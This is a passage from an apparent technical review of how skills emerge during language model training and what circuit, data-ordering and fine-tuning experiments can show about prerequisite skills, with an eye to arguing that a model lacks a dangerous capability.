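Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to give attention heads direct access to the preceding token. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. So an induction head needs information about the preceding token, but it needs a previous-token head only if the architecture provides no other source.

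### Stages, features and hidden breakthroughs

Looking for induction heads in particular will not reveal changes that nobody expected. Hoogland and colleagues, in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), detect stages of training with the local learning coefficient, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a checkpoint. If many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost the same, the coefficient is low. To estimate it, researchers sample sets of weights near the checkpoint and calculate

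λ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours weights with a low loss. For a single weight w, the coefficient is 1/2 if the loss rises as w², 1/4 if it rises as w⁴, which is flatter near zero, and 0 if the weight has no effect. A rising coefficient suggests that the network has started to use more of its weights in ways that affect its predictions.

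*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the five stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, the order one would expect from their wiring. Hoogland and colleagues could not determine the main change in the fifth stage. The local learning coefficient can therefore detect a change without identifying the skill involved.

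Other researchers track features, patterns in a model's activations that respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a grammatical construction. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders, which describe the activations at several checkpoints with one shared list of features, so they could see when each feature formed. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones formed later. The conference version of the paper describes a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase. This order fits the finding that language models first learn how common words and phrases are.

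Ge and colleagues also connected the features to benchmark results using attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to performance. Attribution can show that a checkpoint uses a feature, but not what the model would have learned if that feature had never formed.

Features can also change after the skill they support has emerged. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared early and late Pythia checkpoints and found that features responding to particular tokens faded while detectors for broader grammatical categories grew stronger, even after accuracy had levelled off. Two checkpoints with the same score may therefore reach their answers differently, and a mechanism that was important when a skill emerged may be absent from the finished model.

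Some changes are invisible in the average loss because many sudden improvements at different times add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separated these improvements in two ways. They followed the loss on each example individually, and they divided each change in the weights into movements along different directions. For example x and direction b, the change in loss is approximately

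(slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curves sharply, then grouped examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

They tested the method on a small transformer that added three-digit numbers. Some digits of an answer require carrying a one from the previous column. When they grouped digits by their ordinary loss curves, digits that required a carry made up at most 51 per cent of any group, but with the new method they made up 97 per cent of one group. About 36 per cent of the new method's groups showed a breakthrough after the average loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did. In a small model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical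 description, although they refined these descriptions by hand.

A tester who scores only complete sums would record one emergence time for addition and none for carrying, so she could not compare the two or notice that carrying was missing from her list of tasks. But the method needs closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the loss every 20 training steps, while most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. Their groups also show only which examples improve together, not which improvements depend on others.

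### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

To test dependence, researchers need to intervene during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by clamping some of a network's activations, which means fixing them at chosen values throughout training. A clamped part works correctly from the first step, so they could see how the remaining parts develop.

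One study trained two-layer transformers on sequences containing two labelled images and a third image to classify, which matched one of the first two. The labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time it chose between the two labels with 50 per cent accuracy, then improved abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

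Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into a previous-token step, a matching step and a copying step. They then trained networks with a single second-layer head and supplied different steps from the start of training.

| Parts supplied | How the network learned the rest |
|---|---|
| None | A plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token, without copying its content | A similar plateau and jump |
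| The whole previous-token step | A sharper jump lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | A short plateau, then a jump lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token step and copying | Nearly smooth improvement |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth improvement |

Singh and colleagues explain the jump with a toy model in which the output is the product of three quantities. In a simplified version, a, b and c each start at 0.01 and training tries to make their product 1. The speed at which a grows is

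da/dt = bc(1 − abc).

At the start, a improves at a speed of about 0.0001, because b and c are both small. If b and c are fixed at 1, the speed is 0.99, and a improves quickly and smoothly. Each part of the circuit is similarly hard to learn while the others are poor, because improving it alone hardly reduces the loss. The parts can therefore develop together and produce one abrupt change in behaviour, even though the finished circuit uses them in sequence.

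Which part of the circuit delays its formation also depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, the matching step took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the formation of induction heads, so a tester could not tell from the delay alone which part was responsible.

No particular induction head was necessary. Removing the strongest one from a finished network with eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others together could compensate. Each of the eight could also learn the task as the only one available during training, though more slowly. A study that ablates one head at a time might conclude that none of them matters, when the network needs at least one.

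### Induction heads as possible precursors

A head can also change its role. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry the task information in the function vectors used earlier to predict learning curves. In each of twelve language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, they selected the top 2 per cent of heads of each type. No head was on both lists in seven of the models, and the overlap in the other five was 5 to 15 per cent.

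Function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning a task from a few solved examples. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the function-vector heads, accuracy dropped substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did no more damage than ablating random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed intact.

But induction heads and function-vector heads seemed to be connected during training. Across seven Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens) and strong function-vector heads at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion). These times are approximate because Yin and Steinhardt examined only eight checkpoints of each model. Many heads that became strong function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which later fell. They found no heads that changed in the opposite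 direction.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that one head combines both mechanisms, and its induction score might fall as its attention becomes more varied. They favour the first explanation, partly because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But it does not fully explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. They propose removing induction heads during training as a test.

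Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a closely related test in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models, each with a billion parameters, on the same text. For one, they ignored the prediction error wherever the correct token completed a pair that had already appeared in the context. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal, including most of the reward for copying repeated sequences. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a random repeated sequence with 93.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 13.3 per cent for the altered model. A third model, for which they ignored the same number of positions chosen at random, reached 93.5 per cent, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the difference.

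Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers could not simply be copied, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. When the researchers excluded prompts whose correct answer matched the answer to one of the examples, the altered model did better, by 22.1 per cent to 15.1. Both models started to acquire these abilities at similar points in training, and function-vector heads still formed in the altered model.

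This is strong evidence that the abrupt appearance of many strong induction heads is not a prerequisite for this kind of learning. It doesn't rule out a need for weaker induction, because the altered model could still copy a little. Of its 128 heads, one scored above 80 per cent on the matching test, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues also tried a harsher version that ignored tokens similar to those already seen. Copying fell further, but the model still beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where the two differed significantly. This comparison also excluded prompts that contained the answer.

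The main comparison used one seed, but two more seeds and two larger models gave similar results. Average accuracy was low, so the experiment is more informative about how these skills begin than about how models master them.

The earlier link between induction heads and in-context learning was partly due to how in-context learning was measured. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Şahin and colleagues found that this difference jumped in the ordinary model, but not when they computed it using only tokens that copying could not predict. The ability that emerged with induction heads was therefore largely copying, so its emergence provides little evidence about whether other skills depend on copying.

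### Suppressing attention to grammatical neighbours

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result from a similar intervention. The experiments used BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads specialise in linking grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In three runs with different seeds, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and accuracy on the BLiMP grammar tests began to rise soon afterwards.

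Chen and colleagues tested whether the grammar skills depended on syntactic attention by adding a penalty to the loss whenever a head attended strongly to a grammatical neighbour. In other runs they rewarded such attention, or applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. The table shows their results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of general language tasks on which they fine-tuned each model.

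| Training | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74% | 0.74 | 1.77 |
| Syntactic attention suppressed throughout | 67% | 0.69 | 2.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 0.74 | 1.75 |
| Syntactic attention rewarded throughout | 74% | 0.59 | 2.39 |

Syntactic attention made grammar easier for the model to learn, but much of what BLiMP tests did not require it. Chen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for the model to develop grammatical capabilities. Yet with it suppressed, the model kept about 70 per cent of the ordinary model's advantage over the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also acknowledge that the model eventually found other ways to represent some of the grammar.

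The suppressed model also did worse on general language tasks and on prediction, so even the lost accuracy may be due to general damage from the penalty rather than a specific dependence. Penalising attention between random pairs of words to the same extent would test this, much as Şahin and colleagues did by ignoring random positions.

Two other results are evidence against a simple dependence of capability on syntactic attention. Rewarding syntactic attention did not raise final BLiMP accuracy, and across seeds, models with stronger syntactic attention were not more capable. The model might still need a moderate amount of syntactic attention, beyond which more would not help.

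Suppressing syntactic attention also revealed an alternative strategy that began to reduce the loss at around 6,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty well before this point, syntactic attention developed and the model did slightly better than usual. When they removed it much later, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. They interpret this as competition between the two strategies. A model that has everything it needs to learn a mechanism may therefore still fail to develop it because another formed first.

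### Different circuits for the same skill

Models can also learn the same skill through different mechanisms even when researchers don't suppress one of them. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) found that transformers learned two ways to sort lists, only one of which also worked on longer lists. Both would pass a test on lists of the usual length, but they might need different intermediate skills. A prerequisite that researchers identify in one circuit therefore need not apply to a model that uses the other.

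However, different circuits can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search method can select different but functionally interchangeable groups of components when its inputs change. It also reviews evidence that several circuits, and even several algorithms, can fit the same network's behaviour equally well, and that the number of valid explanations grows with model size. An apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the method used to find their circuits.

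*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) describes three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds, that learned to predict a sequence of four possible symbols in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Their weights differed substantially, but each relied on a three-dimensional core within its activations that encoded the same information about the sequence. If more complex models also share such cores, a dependence found in one might hold in others even if their weights differ. But this task allows few alternatives, because any network that predicts the sequence well has to represent the same few probabilities.

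These findings limit what a suppression experiment can establish. If a harder skill fails to emerge after researchers suppress an easier one, the harder skill may depend on the easier one. The intervention may also have damaged something else, or training may have ended before another mechanism could replace the suppressed one. Longer training and comparison with a control intervention can make these last two explanations less likely, but they don't show whether a model with a different architecture or different training data would develop a substitute.

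Knowing the circuit allows a stronger conclusion when the architecture rules out alternatives. For example, a two-layer attention-only transformer whose first layer has no information about preceding tokens cannot form the standard induction circuit, however long it trains. It might still predict repeated words in another way. To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer would need to show that every workable circuit for the task requires a part the model lacks. None of these studies attempts that for anything as complex as a cyberattack.

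## Experiments that change the training data

A circuit shows how one network performs a task. Researchers can change the training data to test whether other networks could learn the task without a particular skill. If skill A is a prerequisite of skill B, teaching A first should help a network learn B, and a network that never learns A should never learn B, however many examples of B it gets.

Experiments that change the training data test a prerequisite more directly than any other evidence from training, because researchers can vary only the examples while keeping the model, the optimiser and the amount of training the same.

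Many things speed up learning without being necessary, so showing that learning skill A speeds up learning skill B is much weaker than showing that B can't be learned without A. The stronger claim requires training a model on data without examples of A. This is hard for a skill such as forming plurals, because almost all ordinary text contains plurals.

### The skills graph in Skill-It

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, defined what it means for one skill to help with another, aiming to train models on less data. They define a skill as a unit of behaviour with its own set of examples, where training on some of them improves the model's predictions on the rest. This covers narrow tasks, such as writing questions in Spanish, and whole sources of text, such as tax court rulings.

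A model has learned a skill once its loss on unseen examples of that skill falls to a chosen value. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B examples learns B with no more data in total than a model trained on B examples alone. The skills form an ordered skill set if some, but not all, of the possible arrows between them exist.

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples of B to learn B from those examples alone. The table shows when the definition gives an arrow.

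| Total examples needed in an equal mixture | Examples of B among them | Arrow from A to B |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 400 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 500 | Yes |
| 1,200 | 600 | No |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | No |

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples of B to learn B from those alone, but 1,200 examples in total when 600 of them are examples of A. The examples of A helped, because the model needed 400 fewer examples of B. But there is no arrow from A to B, because 600 examples of A replaced only 400 of B. An arrow means that examples of A are, on average, at least as useful for learning B as more examples of B would be.

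A skill can meet this condition without being a prerequisite, since the model may learn B from B examples alone. A true prerequisite can also fail to meet it. Every example that pairs *child* with *CHILDREN* gives the model practice at both forming a plural and capitalising it. Extra examples of *children* might then help less than extra examples of *CHILDREN*, even if the model has to form the plural to get the answer.

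Chen and colleagues find the arrows by training a model on each skill alone and on each pair of skills for a fixed number of steps, then comparing the losses. With 23 skills, this takes 276 runs. Another method needs less compute: train briefly on each skill alone and draw an arrow from that skill to every other skill whose loss falls. They estimate graphs for three data sets and calculate each graph's density, the share of possible arrows that exist.

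| Data set | What counts as a skill | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions and responses) | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions (language tasks) | Category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law (legal text) | Source of the text | 3.9% |

The Alpaca graph has a density of 97.4 per cent, so at least about 95 per cent of skill pairs must have arrows in both directions. Two skills can speed each other up, but if each were a prerequisite of the other, a model could only acquire both at once. Most of the Alpaca arrows are therefore unlikely to represent prerequisites. They were also of little practical use, since sampling the instruction types in equal proportions improved the loss by only 0.007 on average.

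The nearly empty graph for the Pile of Law doesn't rule out prerequisites that its skills have in common. Chen and colleagues interpret an empty graph as a set of independent skills, but their framework is for continuing to train pretrained models. If every legal source requires English grammar, the model already has that skill, and more practice at it will make little difference. An empty graph can therefore show only that the skills do little for one another when training starts from a pretrained model.

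### Helpful and necessary skills

Chen and colleagues then compared training on a target skill alone with training on an equal mixture of the target and other skills.

| Target skill | Skills mixed in | Result of using the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Third variable in a chain of reasoning | First and second variables | Same loss in 35.9% fewer steps |
| Ones digit of a sum | Tens digit | Same loss in 32% fewer steps |
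| Writing questions in Spanish | Writing questions in English, answering questions in both languages | 4.1% lower loss |
| Detecting a text's stance | Matching texts | 11% lower loss |

The reasoning task, called LEGO, gives a model five clauses in scrambled order, such as *r = 1*, *y = not r* and *b = not y*, and asks for the value of one variable. To find *b* by following the chain, the model has to work out that *r* is 1 and *y* is 0. The first two variables look like obvious prerequisites of the third, and practising them helped. With a mixture in which only a third of the questions concerned the third variable, the model learned that variable from about a fifth as many questions about it as it needed without practising the first two.

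But the model trained only on the third variable eventually reached the same loss, so separate practice on the first two was not necessary. It may still have learned to work them out on the way to the third, because every puzzle contains the whole chain. Researchers could check by testing the model on the first two variables, but a poor result would be inconclusive, since a model can use a skill within a larger task and still fail when tested on that skill separately.

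The addition result is the clearest case of one skill helping a model learn another without being required for it. Practice on the tens digit made the ones digit quicker to learn, even though the ones digit of a sum doesn't depend on the tens digits (606 + 879 ends in 5 whatever they are). One possible reason is that the model can reuse much of the same procedure in both columns. A speed-up alone is not enough to infer a prerequisite, because a model that gets the tens digit wrong could still get the ones digit right.

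The Spanish example also shows that composites tend to be rare because they have to meet two conditions at once. Spanish makes up 5 per cent of Natural Instructions and question writing 4 per cent, but question writing in Spanish makes up only 0.2 per cent, which is 5 per cent of 4 per cent. In data like these, a model would probably learn composites after their parts even if learning the parts didn't help it learn the composites. Chen and colleagues' mixture contained equal amounts of all four skills, and the model saw only a quarter as many examples of the target as it did when trained on the target alone. The lower loss therefore cannot be due to the target being more common.

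These mixtures test whether including other skills helps, but not whether they need to come first. Skill-It itself is an algorithm that changes the mixture during training. In its basic form, it multiplies the weight of skill i at each round by

exp(η Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Lⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from skill i to skill j, Lⱼ is the current loss on skill j, and η sets the size of the change. A skill therefore gets more weight while the skills it helps are still poor.

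Changing the mixture in this way raised the saving on the LEGO target from 35.9 to 38.1 per cent. The reduction in loss grew from 4.1 to 5.3 per cent for Spanish questions and from 11 to 13.6 per cent for stance detection. In these cases, most of the benefit came from simply including the helpful skills. Timing mattered more for the addition task, where the saving rose from 32 to 59 per cent.

Skill-It also beat random sampling by about 36 percentage points when the goal was to learn all five LEGO skills (36.5 in the abstract, 35.8 in the introduction). However, the researchers had deliberately unbalanced the data, and sampling the skills equally also greatly reduced the loss on every skill, so part of the gain came from correcting the imbalance.

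### Formal logic before language

A skill can help even when it has no obvious connection with the target. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on formal proofs before it saw any ordinary text. The model had to predict the next step of a proof from the premises, the steps so far and the goal. After about 2.6 billion tokens, they discarded the parts of the network tied to the logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model could therefore carry over ways of processing sequences, but no knowledge of words.

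The experiment compared a model prepared on logic with one prepared on nested brackets, one prepared on sorting and set operations, and one with no preparation. On 17 tasks from Liu, Sun and colleagues' suite, final average accuracy was 87.4 per cent after logic, 80.3 per cent after brackets, 77.3 per cent without preparation and 76.8 per cent after sorting and set operations. Early training on these last, simple procedures therefore brought no overall gain. On the BLiMP grammar tests, all four models reached about 80 per cent within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then stayed close together.

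Cheng and colleagues report that the model prepared on logic reached 80 per cent average accuracy with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the unprepared model. This is hard to reconcile with the unprepared model's final score of 77.3 per cent. Either that model passed 80 per cent earlier and then got worse, or the 36 billion figure refers to something else.

The reported gains in composition are also weaker evidence than they appear. Four of the six composition tasks have single-letter answers. In each published example of these, the answer is the first letter of the word in the question, sometimes with its case changed, so the shortcuts in Liu, Sun and colleagues' first-letter tasks are a problem here too. The other two tasks have six true-or-false questions each, and a model that guesses has an 11 per cent chance of scoring above 80 per cent on each.

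Even if all the gains are real, formal logic is not a prerequisite for ordinary language skills, since the unprepared model learned many of them without it. Cheng and colleagues also measured how similar the learning order was between each pair of models, given their different starts, and found the following correlations.

| Preparation of the two models | Spearman correlation | Tasks compared |
|---|---|---|
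| None and brackets | 0.800 | 14 |
| None and sorting | 0.768 | 10 |
| None and logic | 0.801 | 14 |
| Brackets and sorting | 0.768 | 11 |
| Brackets and logic | 0.557 | 15 |
| Sorting and logic | 0.904 | 13 |

The number of tasks differs between pairs of models, probably because the researchers compared only tasks that both models had learned. If so, the correlations are not inflated by unlearned tasks tied for last place, and they suggest that models learn the skills they have in common in a similar order.

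Differences between the pairs are much weaker evidence. With so few tasks, a rough 95 per cent interval runs from 0.06 to 0.83 for the lowest correlation and from 0.70 to 0.97 for the highest, so the intervals overlap. Each type of preparation also had only one full training run. To tell whether logic changes the order at all, researchers would need to know how much two unprepared models differ when only the seed changes. All four models learned from the same web text, so their common order may reflect that text rather than any dependence between skills.

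### Reordering the same data

Another approach keeps all the examples and changes only their order. A curriculum usually goes from easy to hard. If early skills were prerequisites of later ones, a curriculum that taught the early skills first should help, and the reverse order should hurt. The results so far are mixed. In the LEGO experiments, the model got stuck on four of the five skills whether the examples were sorted from easy to hard, sorted from hard to easy, or shuffled.

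Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, tested curricula on a larger scale. They trained Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They either shuffled the text or sorted it by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or how varied the verbs are. A few runs used a model with a billion parameters.

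To look for phases of training, Elgaar and Amiri computed 14 statistics of the network's weights at each checkpoint of the smallest model. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. Under every ordering, the network passed through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. They conclude that curricula change what happens within phases of training without creating new phases.

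These phases describe the weights rather than skills, so two models could pass through the same phases while learning skills in different orders. The researchers also fitted one set of five states to all the orderings together, so they could easily have missed a small phase that occurs in only one curriculum.

The tests of individual skills gave no simple ranking of the orderings. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the 410-million-parameter model. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 points on average, though it raised accuracy slightly in the largest of these models. Reversing the verb ordering for a 31-million-parameter model removed much of the original ordering's accuracy advantage, so direction mattered in that case.

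A curriculum can also help for reasons unrelated to prerequisites. With shuffled text, models of up to 160 million parameters became unstable late in training and their loss got worse. The sorted text largely prevented this, but the difference mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters. If early skills had unlocked later ones, there would be no obvious reason for the benefit to fade in larger models.

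The word-frequency ordering put rare words and much of the computer code first, because such text was easier for the models to predict. Medical abstracts were most common near the middle and general web pages near the end, so the order did not resemble a school curriculum. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of changing the source, and they suggest sorting text within each source instead.

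A robot experiment seems to offer stronger evidence that some learning orders are unavoidable. Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, trained a small network to count up to ten balls from camera images recorded as a robot arm moved to each ball in turn. The network learned the small numbers first whether they presented the numbers from small to large, from large to small, or in random order. They suggest that counting to a large number requires being able to count reliably to each smaller one.

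However, the order applied only within each epoch (a complete pass through the data), and training lasted 250 epochs. Even when the large numbers came first, the network had seen every number by the end of the first epoch. If the researchers tested it at the end of each epoch, the small numbers would also have been the most recent examples. The small-to-large order is therefore the better test of recency, and the small numbers emerged first in that order too.

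Small numbers also made up more of the data, which Shangguan and colleagues list as a limitation. Training on equally many examples of each number would show whether frequency explains the order of learning. A comparison network that used only images was partly accurate on every number, including nine and ten, from early in training. It was probably estimating rather than counting, but a tester who looked only at its answers might not notice.

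Random order gave the best results overall. With a tenth of the data and no earlier visual training, the network reached 90.1 per cent accuracy when trained on numbers in random order, 85.7 per cent from small to large and 84.0 per cent from large to small. Even if the network has to learn small numbers first, presenting them first is evidently not the best way to teach it larger ones.

The same study also shows why claims that one task helps another need a control. Networks that learned to predict the arm's joint positions along with the count were more accurate at counting than networks that used only images. But when the researchers assigned the target positions to the wrong examples, the best network's accuracy barely changed, from 96.8 to 96.6 per cent, so the improvement did not come from correct information about the arm's movements. Researchers who find that A speeds up B should likewise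 check that a scrambled version of A does not speed it up just as much.

### Prerequisite graphs drawn by a language model

Measuring every dependency between skills with Skill-It's method quickly becomes impractical. An alternative is to ask a language model which skills depend on which. *CurLL* (Kalyan, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,343 detailed learning goals for children up to age ten. It took the goals from a US framework for early education and the Cambridge primary curriculum, and divided them into five stages. Google's Gemma 3 model then predicted which goals were prerequisites of others and rated the strength of each connection from 1 to 5.

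Most arrows between stages run from earlier ones to later ones, and Kalyan and colleagues treat this as a check on the graph. They acknowledge that some arrows run backwards because the language model made errors. For example, one arrow makes an English skill from the third stage a prerequisite for a science skill from the second.

An arrow in the expected direction may be wrong too. Gemma could produce the overall pattern just by ranking the goals by difficulty, or by age group if the descriptions included it. Neither would show that one goal requires another. Testing all the pairs would take about 900,000 training runs, but researchers could test a random sample of the arrows to see how many are correct.

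Such a check would still provide evidence about language models, whereas the original curricula describe how adults teach children. A model may learn to write about a science experiment without the reading or social skills a child would need in class. The curriculum is a reasonable source of hypotheses about prerequisites, but its order partly reflects teaching practice.

Kalyan and colleagues also generated 23.4 billion tokens of text for the five stages. They trained a 135-million-parameter model on single stages, on mixtures of stages and on the stages in sequence. Training on a late stage alone comes close to withholding the earlier skills, but it removes only the dedicated practice and not all the examples. The late-stage text was generated by Gemma, and a passage for ten-year-olds still uses the simple words and sentences that a five-year-old learns.

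### Withholding a skill

Withholding the examples labelled A is not the same as withholding skill A. Suppose researchers remove every example with one, two or three balls from the counting data and train the robot's network on four to ten. If it learns to count seven balls, it did not need practice at naming small numbers. But the arm still passes the first three balls on its way to the seventh, so the network may represent *three* without ever having to output it.

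To check whether the network had already learned to count small numbers, researchers could train only its output on a few examples of them. If it then named them correctly almost at once, it probably had the skill already, and the experiment had withheld only the answers. If it still could not name them but continued to count seven balls correctly, that would be strong evidence that it had learned to count seven without first learning to count smaller numbers.

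Withholding examples of a skill is harder in ordinary text, where they are scattered and rarely labelled. Even after Şahin and colleagues removed most of the training signal for copying, their model could still copy a little. Skills that appear mainly in recognisable documents, such as programming in a particular language, would be easier to remove than forming plurals.

As in the circuit experiments, a skill that fails to emerge may only be delayed. In the LEGO experiments, the model needed about 56 per cent more steps to learn the third variable without practice on the first two. If Chen and colleagues had stopped both runs as soon as the model trained on the mixture succeeded, the other model would have seemed unable to learn the skill.

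## What fine-tuning checkpoints reveals about skills that prompting misses

Almost all the learning orders described so far, including the one Liu and colleagues found in ten models, come from checkpoints that researchers tested without training them further. But an inability argument has to cover what a model could do after serious elicitation, which usually includes fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning could change the order in which skills appear. Suppose that prompting first elicits the plural at 30 billion tokens and the capitalised plural at 50 billion. A few hundred training examples might teach the plural from the 20-billion checkpoint onwards and the capitalised plural from the 10-billion checkpoint. A developer who relied on the prompted order would then be wrong about which skill an attacker could obtain first.

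### Progress that prompts don't show

In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. When they prompted the original checkpoints with four solved examples, the model improved early in pretraining and then levelled off on some tasks, such as HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible ending to a passage). It made no progress on three others: MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), XSum (summarising a news article) and BoolQ (answering yes-or-no questions about a passage).

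Fine-tuning on 6,000 MNLI examples greatly raised the score at every checkpoint. After fine-tuning, later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, although their prompted scores had been the same. Pretraining had evidently been improving something relevant to the task all along. A researcher who only prompted the checkpoints would have concluded that the model never learned MNLI and ranked it tied for last in the order of acquisition.

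Fine-tuning did not help with HellaSwag, even at early checkpoints that did badly on it. But Sun and Dredze tested HellaSwag after fine-tuning on general instructions, not on HellaSwag questions, so this was a weaker attempt to elicit the skill. They also studied the checkpoints of only one small model and did not repeat the fine-tuning with different seeds.

These results don't show whether a checkpoint already had the skill or learned it from the 6,000 examples. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by eliciting a skill without changing any weights. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time from about step 8,000, and others never did.

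Park and colleagues then tried exaggerating the blue in the request and, separately, adjusting the model's internal activations towards blue. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. Neither worked much earlier, so the interventions alone were not creating the picture. In a second experiment, with photographs of faces, a model never produced women with hats when prompted, even after 2 million steps, but did when the researchers intervened on its activations.

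The point in training when a skill first appears under prompting can therefore be when the model learned to connect a request with a skill it already had. These were small image models, and it is unclear how often the same delay occurs in language models.

### How far fine-tuning moves emergence

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, measured the effect of fine-tuning on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). For each task they fitted the formula

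accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A sets how steeply accuracy rises once the loss falls below E. Here emergence means the start of improvement, not the passing of a fixed threshold.

Fine-tuning raised E, so that weaker checkpoints could do the task, and more fine-tuning examples raised it further. Snell and colleagues described the shift as

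E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and k, α and C are fitted to the results. Setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt gives an estimate of when the skill will appear without fine-tuning. Using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, nearly all of which still failed the tasks when prompted, they predicted E to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks. (Nats are the units of loss. A model whose loss is 0.1 lower gives the correct next token about 10 per cent more probability on average.)

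The predictions extended to models trained with 4.3 times as much compute for MMLU and 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 2.3 times for CoLA and 1.9 times for CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues also tried APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 per cent of problems. They predicted that the skill would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but had no model that large to test.

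The formula implies that a task's emergence point depends on the amount of fine-tuning. The order of two skills could therefore change, with one emerging first when checkpoints are fine-tuned on 100 examples and the other emerging first with 10,000. A learning order based on fine-tuning should be reported with the amount used, which for a safety case should be at least as much as a determined attacker could manage.

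Snell and colleagues did not compare the order in which models learned the four tasks, none of which was built from another. They also leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a skill the model already has or helps the model learn it faster. This makes little difference to a prerequisite claim, because such a claim covers every way of training the model.

### Reinforcement learning and missing parts

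In reinforcement learning (RL), a model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics, the model usually gets no worked solutions, so it has to build on what it can already do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to successive checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised its accuracy on GSM8K from about 2 to 18 per cent. However, at some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, RL failed with some random seeds, and the reported scores exclude those runs. A developer who tried RL only once could therefore wrongly conclude that a checkpoint can't learn from it.

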